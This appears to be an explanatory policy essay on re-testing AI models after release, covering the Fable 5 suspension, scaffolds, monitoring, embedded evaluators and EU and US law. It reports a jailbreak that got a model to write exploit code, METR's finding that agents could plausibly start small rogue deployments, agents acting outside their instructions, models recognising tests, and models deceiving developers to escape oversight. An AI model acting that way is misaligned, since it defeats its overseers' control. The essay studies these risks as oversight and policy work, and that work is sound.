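A real withdrawal took place in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, the British AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful help.

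Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5, also found these flaws, and every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

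The argument about alternatives seems fairly strong here too, because it concerns one specific ability that other models already offered. But it doesn't rule out that the same bypass could unlock something more dangerous. Anthropic also warned that if governments recalled models over every narrow jailbreak, they would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary credited the company with "significant progress" on the risks and allowed release to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. ABC News reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to American organisations that the government had approved.

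Fable returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. It also interrupts more ordinary programming work. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from getting dangerous help. It considers the Amazon bypass an example of getting only slightly past them.

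Anthropic also made four commitments to the government, though it doesn't describe them as formal conditions for lifting the order. It will provide earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, dedicate staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. It is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it, and how easily others can find it.

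The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model from all its users within hours and restore it 19 days later with different safeguards. That is strong evidence against the premise that nobody can correct a release, at least for hosted models. It is weaker evidence that a correction will come in time, because Amazon's researchers reported what they had found, which a criminal would not have done, and because the problem was a gap in the safeguards rather than a gradual rise in capability. The withdrawal also seriously disrupted users who had done nothing wrong, and a company that expects such disruption may hesitate to withdraw a model on its own initiative.

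### Assessments that survive the argument

The argument is strongest against releasing the weights of a leading model on the grounds that it is slightly below a threshold. The model's capability can rise after release by an amount nobody can predict, and the developer can't withdraw the weights. A good test before release is still worth doing because it may stop the release, but nobody can reliably say how long a reassuring result will stay valid.

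By the same argument, a test of the bare model can't support broad claims about safety. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. A score with such uncertain reliability can't justify releasing a model for use in untried scaffolds.

A finding that a model is dangerous generally stays valid longer than a finding that it is safe. If testers show that a model can carry out a dangerous attack, later enhancements won't make that finding obsolete, although better defences might. The finding justifies adding safeguards even if the test underestimated the model's capability. A low score can also remain useful for years if the model is so far below the threshold that no plausible enhancement would close the gap.

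If a hosted model is close to a threshold, an assessment can support a limited claim even when it can't support a permanent one. For example, if the developer monitors for misuse and can withdraw access, it might conclude that the model is acceptable for six months, in named scaffolds and up to a stated computing budget. Someone can check each part of that claim later, and if one part fails, the developer may not have to redo the whole assessment. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a changed prompt, a model update or a new kind of request should reopen the parts of an assessment that depend on it. It also argues that the amount of new testing should reflect the stakes and how well the evaluator understands the change.

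Some risks aren't tied to one model or one release date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which followed its first study of several companies' most capable internal models, concluded that regularly assessing a whole company looks much more promising than assessing a single model at its public launch. METR was writing about models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and it has an interest in the method because it developed it. But a company-wide assessment can also cover the scaffolds, monitoring and security that determine what a model can do after launch, and evaluators can repeat it when any of these change.

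## When to test a released model again

If a release decision depends on a claim that holds only for six months or only in named scaffolds, someone has to decide when to check the claim again. A re-test trigger is an event or date that obliges the developer to check it. The trigger can be further training, such as a new round of fine-tuning, or elapsed time, such as six months since the last test. It can also be a change outside the model, such as a stronger public scaffold, a new way around the safeguards or a serious incident.

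### One scaffold and three triggers

In an invented example, a developer tests a hosted model on 15 January. The model solves 28 of 100 hacking tasks, below the threshold of 60, and the developer releases it. On 20 April a university group publishes a scaffold with which the model solves 56. The developer has not trained the model since January. A full re-test takes four weeks, and a rerun of the January tasks takes two weeks.

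| Trigger | What happens | When the developer has a new result |
|---|---|---|
| Next training run | Nothing, because no training follows | Never, for this model |
| Every six months | A full test starts on 15 July | Mid-August |
| Every three months | The test of 15 April just misses the scaffold, and the next starts on 15 July | Mid-August |
| Outside change | The developer reruns the January tasks in the new scaffold | Early May |

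The three-month schedule does no better than the six-month one here because of unlucky timing. If a new scaffold is equally likely to appear on any day, the average wait for the next scheduled test is half the interval, and running the test takes more time.

If only training triggers a new test, the January result is left in place indefinitely. The developer may well test the model's successor in the new scaffold, but that would not be a test of the old model, which customers may keep using for a year or more.

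An outside trigger, such as news of a better scaffold, prompts a retest fastest, but it fails if an attacker builds the scaffold privately and the developer never hears about it. Gradual improvement can also go unnoticed. Five unrelated changes that each raise the score by 15% will together double it, though none may look important enough to justify a test. A scheduled test would detect both kinds of gain if the testers had improved their own scaffolds to match. A developer therefore needs both a schedule and an outside trigger, and should retest at whichever comes first.

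The model's score has doubled from 28 to 56, which is 4 tasks below the threshold of 60. Someone else could get at least 56 and possibly more, so the doubled score isn't enough to determine whether the model is dangerous. It should trigger a new test, and any decision should be based on the result.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, suggests testing when a model exceeds the previous best during training or deployment, when the developer changes the system significantly (by adding web search or a fine-tuning service, for example), and when outside developments affect capability. Its examples of outside developments include "the release of new agent frameworks" and new methods of eliciting capabilities or getting around safeguards. AISI presented this as a more sophisticated approach than its practice at the time, which combined tests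 before deployment with some tests afterwards.

A developer that ran a full assessment for every new scaffold would do little else. AISI's answer is to test in tiers:

- **Light:** automated tests, with results checked and reported within one to two weeks. AISI has low confidence that they find a model's best performance.
- **Standard:** one to two weeks of testing that includes manual elicitation, new attack strategies and some work by experts.
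- **Elevated:** several weeks of expert attacks on the model, sometimes with studies of how much it helps people do a harmful task.

A worrying result in one tier triggers testing in the next. In the example, a result of 56 out of 100 would clearly justify moving beyond the light tier. AISI does not say how often a light test gives false reassurance, which is the main weakness of the design.

### What the companies' frameworks require

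Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that current safety frameworks already test models with good scaffolds but "schedule re-assessment around training events", so nobody examines a scaffold that someone rewrites between assessments. They are largely right about scaffolds built by outsiders, but they understate how much the frameworks use fixed dates for re-assessment.

Anthropic has scheduled reassessments by time since its 2023 policy, which called for a check for new enhancements every three months. The 2024 version called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The 2026 rewrite relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic committed to publishing every three to six months. An outsider's scaffold from April would therefore be discussed by autumn at the latest. But the current policy doesn't specify which evaluations Anthropic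 must run, so the company could discuss the scaffold without rerunning the January tasks with it.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company has since been rewriting, applies to new and updated deployments. These include new frontier models and significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning or publishing its weights. Adding a much stronger scaffold to OpenAI's own product could also count. A university's scaffold is not an OpenAI deployment, so on a plain reading it does not trigger a new test, although OpenAI could still choose to run one.

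The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The scaffold in the example raises performance without creating a new version, so on a strict reading no further assessment is required, although a model in a new scaffold could be considered in effect a new version. Adding a sentence about outside enhancements, as AISI did, would easily remove the doubt.

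A fixed reporting schedule also causes delays. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described its models as of 15 July. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, about sixteen weeks after that date. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A delay of that length matters because the disagreement was over a threshold meant to give early warning.

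### How long a result stays informative

The frameworks give little evidence for choosing either a three-month or a six-month interval between tests. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) offers a way to calculate an interval and describes a case in which a deployed agent changed without a recorded release.

The agent conducts job interviews by voice and video for a recruitment company. Between March and August 2026, trained reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, on points such as interruptions, delays and coherence. In that period, the company logged three changes that could affect the agent's behaviour, one in April and two in July.

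In Zhang and Esposito's model, reliability in week t is a hidden quantity θ:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + repair(t) + noise(t)

Repairs are changes the engineers make on purpose. Noise covers everything the company's records don't explain, and its variance per week is q. After an evaluation, some uncertainty remains about the true state, with variance P. Each later week adds q to it. If D is the size of a change the company would care about, the result stops being informative after

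s = (D² − P) / q weeks

With invented values of 0.11 for D², 0.01 for P and 0.02 for q, that is five weeks. Zhang and Esposito estimated roughly the same for the real agent, taking D as the largest change they saw at a logged release. They call the estimate imprecise because a few sudden steps account for most of the unexplained movement.

They don't establish what caused those steps. The company used fixed names for the models it rented, but a supplier can alter the model it serves under a fixed name. The company also stored some settings outside the code repository, and the mix of candidates may have changed. A developer who relied on the release log to decide when to re-test would have missed any of these changes.

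The best interval between evaluations also depends on cost. If an evaluation costs c, and κ measures how much the company loses by acting on an out-of-date estimate, then in the simplest case the best interval is

h = √(2c / κq)

The interval is shorter when change is faster or the stakes are higher, and longer when tests are more expensive. Because it varies with the square root of each quantity, an agent that drifts four times as fast needs testing only twice as often. A developer can at least see from the formula which quantities it would have to estimate to defend a six-month interval.

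Neither formula applies directly to dangerous capabilities. The study measured reliability at one company, and 73% of the agent's critical failures were mismatches between sound and picture. The noise in the mathematical model also has no upward or downward trend, while reachable capability mostly rises. Steady growth can push an AI model that is near a threshold past it before the uncertainty has grown much, so the safe interval between tests may be shorter than the one the formula gives.

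The pace of growth can also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate concerns new models, but if enhancements to released models sped up by the same factor, capabilities would grow as much in a six-month interval between tests as they used to in a year.

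In Zhang and Esposito's study, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's total improvement of 0.53 over the period. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores flattened, which hid the agent's progress. A developer that re-tests in July with new graders or a different token limit could likewise underestimate or overestimate a model's improvement. Having the new graders re-score some of the January answers would show how much their grading differs from that of the original graders.

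Zhang and Esposito also checked the scores against customer complaints, which reviewers do not control. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems, which fits the adjusted scores.

### What monitoring can reveal

A company that hosts a model may be able to detect a better scaffold before anyone publishes it. The scaffold sends its instructions, tool descriptions and accumulated results to the model with every call, so much of its design passes through the company's servers. The company could group similar requests and track how far runs get before they fail. If hacking runs from one group of accounts suddenly went from ten successful steps to two hundred while the weights stayed the same, someone would probably have built a better scaffold. That would be a good reason to re-test the model, possibly months before any publication.

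A developer's logs don't show what the scaffold does elsewhere. An attacker can split an attack between several companies' models, spread it over many accounts, or keep the most revealing steps on a private computer, so that each developer sees only ordinary programming questions. A security company testing its own network may also look exactly like a criminal attacking someone else's. Logs record only what people tried, which can fall well short of what the model could do in the best available scaffold, so a month without suspicious activity is weak evidence that R(t) has stayed low.

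*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating this kind of monitoring as a statistical problem. An auditor writes down a constraint that the deployed system should satisfy, uses samples of the system's use to estimate how likely it is to violate the constraint, and repeats the estimate as the system and its users change. This gives a probability with a stated uncertainty, which is more informative than a pass or a fail.

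Rare harms are hard to rule out by random sampling. If an auditor checks n randomly chosen sessions and finds no violation, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. If 3,000 sessions are clean, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but on a service with 10 million sessions a day, that could still mean almost 10,000 violations daily. Random samples are therefore useful for finding common faults, but the search for serious misuse has to concentrate on suspicious sessions, and its results depend on how well the developer can recognise them.

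The constraint also has to be clear in advance. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, while its maker replied that its scores were calibrated across groups. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, so more data would not have settled the dispute. Vadlamani and colleagues say that definitions of safety are even vaguer. A company that waits for an incident before deciding what counts as unacceptable help with hacking risks the same kind of dispute.

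Systems with memory make the sampling harder. An agent that keeps notes from earlier jobs may be much more capable for one customer than for another, although both use the same weights. A tester who loads a fresh copy will miss any capability the notes add. The tester would have to copy the notes, with the customer's permission, or build comparable ones by running the agent on several months of simulated work. Vadlamani and colleagues make the related point that an average over all uses can hide the tasks on which a system behaves badly, so auditors should probably sample the longest-running and most heavily customised agents separately.

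### Assessing a company on a schedule

Some evaluators have begun to assess whole companies periodically. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which private facts it could disclose, and then published one report on all four. METR designed the exercise to recur periodically and did not tie it to any public release.

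METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, which is a reason to repeat the assessment.

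METR acknowledges the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out before it approved the use of its private information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Unlike in some earlier arrangements, however, the companies had no right to approve the public report.

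In September 2026 several companies promised to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that this is too late for dangers that arise while a company is using the model internally. Its example is the Hugging Face breach, one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. The breach arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo also argues that testing only the final version reveals little about the company's own monitoring and procedures. Models may also recognise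 that they are being tested.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team of six researchers had started work with company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The researchers can publish their findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

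OpenAI's programme is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work there for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and plans a second study of its monitoring.
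- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each study needs. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

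Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so much that Apollo could not answer its main questions.

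### Access and evidence

Even generous access may produce little that the public can use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title, and METR's study of research at Anthropic illustrates it. METR reviewed internal data, interviewed about fifteen staff and could share its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, under an arrangement that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them. So the public has to trust METR's judgement on a question that METR found hard even with access to every document.

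Access is still useful despite this objection, because an evaluator without access would have had even less to go on, but the objection shows that the terms of access matter. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators have full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on their findings. They also want companies to embed several organisations and to let those organisations explain where their conclusions differ.

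Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising embedded evaluations around specific safety claims, which the developer states and the evaluator tries to verify or refute. At OpenAI, one such claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This makes it easier to tell whether access led to evidence, because each claim ends up supported, refuted or unresolved. Apollo warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

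The same method would suit a released model. A developer could claim that no public scaffold with a budget of €20,000 brings the model within ten tasks of its threshold. An evaluator could then try to refute the claim every few months. None of OpenAI's four pilots does this. They focus on how models behave in training and inside the company, so they mostly add scrutiny before release and might not detect the April scaffold. However, an embedded team could re-test quickly if asked, because it already has access to the model and knows the earlier results.

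### Cost, and who tests open weights

The cost of a re-test varies widely. AISI's hacking attempts with 50 million tokens averaged about $10 each, so running 71 exercises five times in a new scaffold would cost around $3,500 in computing. That is a trivial amount for a company that trains leading models, so expense is hardly a good reason to skip a light-tier re-test when a scaffold doubles a relevant score.

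Deeper assessments cost more because they require more of skilled people's time. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the Anthropic study for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. At METR's level of effort, that would occupy two or three people for nearly the whole year at each company. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each main area of its work in 2026, one of which was regular risk assessment across the industry. That seems a small sum for the companies being assessed, but skilled evaluators without financial ties to those companies are probably harder to find than the money.

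Anyone with enough computing power can re-test an open-weight model, because the original weights remain available. The developer is an obvious candidate because it has the original results, but once it has moved on to newer models it has little reason to fund a test whose results may embarrass it. Universities and independent evaluators could do the work, though few are equipped to test whether a model can help with dangerous biology or large network attacks.

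Government institutes seem best placed for those subjects. AISI has periodically run its automated and agent tests on publicly available systems, mainly as a baseline for judging new ones. It could also regularly test the most widely used open-weight models, including the strongest fine-tuned versions, in the best scaffolds available at the time. The models could not be recalled after a bad result, but defenders could learn from it which attacks to prepare for, and the next developer could learn how far capability rose after an earlier release. AISI might have to withhold the details of the scaffold, since anyone with the weights could copy it.

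## Legal duties after a model is released or modified

In the earlier example, a university's scaffold raised the number of hacking tasks a hosted model solved from 28 to 56, just below the developer's threshold of 60. The developer may choose to test the model again. Any legal duty to do so depends on where it offers the model, and in December 2026 only the European rules come close to imposing one.

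| | Who has to assess | What creates a duty after release | Does someone else's scaffold count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The original provider, and in rare cases someone who modifies the model heavily | Good reason to think the earlier justification no longer holds; for leading models, usually also six months | Yes, for the original provider, if it materially changes the risk |
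| California's SB 53 | Large companies that trained a very large model | Releasing a substantially modified version | Only if the developer's own framework makes it count |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same companies | The same event | As in California |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nobody, because taking part is voluntary | None in the published text | Not in the published text |

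### Keeping a European assessment current

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly the company that develops a broadly capable model and puts it on the European market. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced ones. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate other models. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's transparency rules unless they have systemic risk.

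According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. An update by that provider therefore never counts as a new model, and the provider's duties for the existing model continue.

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Four of its provisions are relevant to capability gains after release.

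The Future of Life Institute summarises the rule as requiring elicitation to match likely misusers and the model's expected use. Expected use includes the products the company plans to build and the scaffolds it knows people use with similar models. If rivals' models already run in strong coding scaffolds, a developer can't comply by testing its model without one, but it can't be expected to match scaffolds that don't exist yet.

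**Safety margins.** A provider that judges a risk acceptable must leave a margin for capability gains after the assessment (later growth), for under-elicitation (the test-date shortfall) and for safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't set the size of this margin, so the provider chooses one and justifies it in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The provider must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This comes close to requiring each provider to write its own trigger for re-testing, such as a public scaffold that lets the model complete more than 45 tasks.

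A provider must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more inference compute, a change in how people build the model into other systems, and better evaluation methods. If the provider itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. It must also update the Model Reports for its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

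Providers have to gather information after release about what the model can do and how people use it. The Code's suggested methods include public leaderboards, bug bounties, and watching software repositories and forums. Under the Code, providers should also give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

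These provisions would probably oblige the developer in the example to act on the April scaffold. Monitoring should find the scaffold, since the group published it, and the jump from 28 to 56 closes most of the gap to the threshold. The weak points are the words "materially" and "reasonable". Under the Code, the update is due within a reasonable time, with no fixed number of weeks. One exception to the six-month rule covers models whose capabilities have not changed, and a developer might argue that a scaffold changes only how people use a model. The Code's own examples weaken that argument, because they include new tools and extra inference compute as changes in a model's capabilities or in what it can access.

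Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether companies comply, because the full Model Reports go to the AI Office. The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now demand information, get access to models, order recalls and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025, which outsiders have had the longest time to enhance, have until August 2027 to comply.

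### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the core test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Few modifiers could judge that with confidence, so the Commission added an indicative criterion that is easier to check, which is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

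For a model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table compares the enhancements described earlier with that threshold, assuming each would take the same share of training compute on this model as on the one researchers studied.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of training compute | FLOP on this model | Distance below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
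| Fine-tuning to use a browser (WebGPT) | Perhaps 20 on questions of fact | 0.01% | 10^21 | 3,300 times |
| Verifier that rates 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | 0.05% | 5 × 10^21 | 670 times |
| Fine-tuning on scientific text (Minerva) | About 5 on science tests | 10% | 10^24 | 3.3 times |
| Reasoning training | About 10 on many tests | Under 20% | Under 2 × 10^24 | At least 1.7 times |
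| Scaffold that searches through actions (LATS) | Over 10 on short programming tasks | None | 0 | Never reaches it |

All five fall below the threshold, including reasoning training, which produced one of the largest single jumps anyone has measured. The criterion is based on how much compute a modifier uses, regardless of how much capability the model gains. Someone who continues ordinary training with a third more compute reaches the threshold, but gets a compute-equivalent gain of at most about 1.3 because their method is no better. Someone who trains a verifier can gain far more while staying hundreds of times below the threshold.

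Crossing the threshold would also be expensive. Wei and colleagues improved a hacking agent with eight hours on an H100 processor, which cost less than $36. Even at the chip's peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, eight hours comes to about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the lowest threshold the Commission uses. At the same hourly price, and with chips running at 40% of their peak, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $10 million. For a model trained with ten times the compute, the threshold would be ten times higher and reaching it would cost about $100 million, so outsiders can change the largest models most without becoming providers. Several groups can also modify a model in turn without any of them crossing the threshold. If five groups each add fine-tuning worth 10% of the original compute, they use half of the original compute in total, but each stays below the one-third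 threshold.

The Commission uses compute thresholds to decide which models count as general-purpose because providers can estimate compute fairly easily, although its guidelines call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The case for a simple test is stronger for modifiers, who are far more numerous than providers and mostly smaller. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold for modifiers as high and says that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

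Still, the criterion is only indicative. The guidelines aren't binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission expects to assess individual cases. The Commission could in principle argue that a small fine-tuning run was a significant change if it made a model far better at designing pathogens. But the FAQ ties the exceptional circumstances specifically to the one-third figure, so a modifier who read only the FAQ would reasonably conclude that a small run wouldn't count as one.

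Orrick notes that a modifier who becomes a provider has duties limited to the modification. The original provider keeps its own duties, so both may have to comply, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* by the law firm Slaughter and May.

A developer who only builds scaffolds is further from counting as a model provider under the EU AI Act than any fine-tuner, because they train nothing. They make an AI system, which the Act regulates separately and mostly according to its use. The model's provider must keep its technical documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build on the model. Those companies have no general duty under the Act to tell the provider what they find, even if a scaffold doubles the model's hacking score.

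### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers "frontier developers", those who have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident involving weapons of mass destruction, a crime the model commits without human supervision, or loss of control over the model.

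After a first release, the main event that creates a duty is deploying "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the modified version, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. The statute does not define "substantially modified", and each large developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a modification qualifies.

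The April scaffold would not trigger that duty, because the developer has deployed nothing new. Three other provisions operate after release, but none of them would clearly catch it:

- Large developers have to review the framework at least once a year. This is a review of the document, and it doesn't oblige anyone to rerun a test.
- Large developers send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Use by customers is outside this schedule.
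- Frontier developers have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Nearly all the listed incidents require that harm has already happened. (The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape oversight.) A new scaffold that could cause harm is not an incident.

SB 53 may have more effect through the promises companies make themselves. A large developer has to comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer's framework promised a new test whenever a public scaffold doubled a relevant score, California could enforce that promise. The developer could also remove the promise, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. A company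 that wants to avoid penalties therefore has some reason to promise little, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company subject to the penalty.

The statute covers scaffolds in one place, where it excludes from catastrophic risk any harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This implies that harm through someone else's scaffold counts if the model contributed materially and the risk was foreseeable. A careful developer should therefore consider likely scaffolds in its assessment before release, though the statute gives no method for doing so.

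The law is unclear about fine-tuners. The compute total for a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another adds 10^25. The model's total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the 10^26 threshold. But whether a person is a frontier developer depends on how much compute that person has used, and neither company has used 10^26. If the original run counted towards the second company's total, anyone who fine-tuned a 10^26 model, however briefly, would also be a frontier developer. The legislature probably didn't intend that, since it wrote in its findings of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged there that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need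 another law. From January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 with a memorandum that criticised its lack of "adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same compute threshold, revenue test and trigger for modified versions.

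The act is stricter in some respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, and a second violation can cost up to $3 million. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, or earlier if there is a "material change" to the information in it. The information the act lists concerns the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, so a model's hacking score could double without requiring a new filing.

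The bigger difference is that New York can add to its rules without a new statute. The act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to write regulations, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the department may consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could use this power to ask for updated assessments after major outside enhancements. It is uncertain whether a court would accept a rule that went beyond reporting.

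A third state had passed a law on safety frameworks by August 2026, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. ARI wants the federal government to hold every covered developer's framework to minimum standards. Those standards could specify when a model must be re-tested, which would remove the advantage a company now gets from promising less than its rivals.

### Voluntary access before release

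The federal government has taken a different approach, based on classified tests and agreements with companies. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The access period therefore ends when the first of those partners gets the model, possibly some time before the public does.

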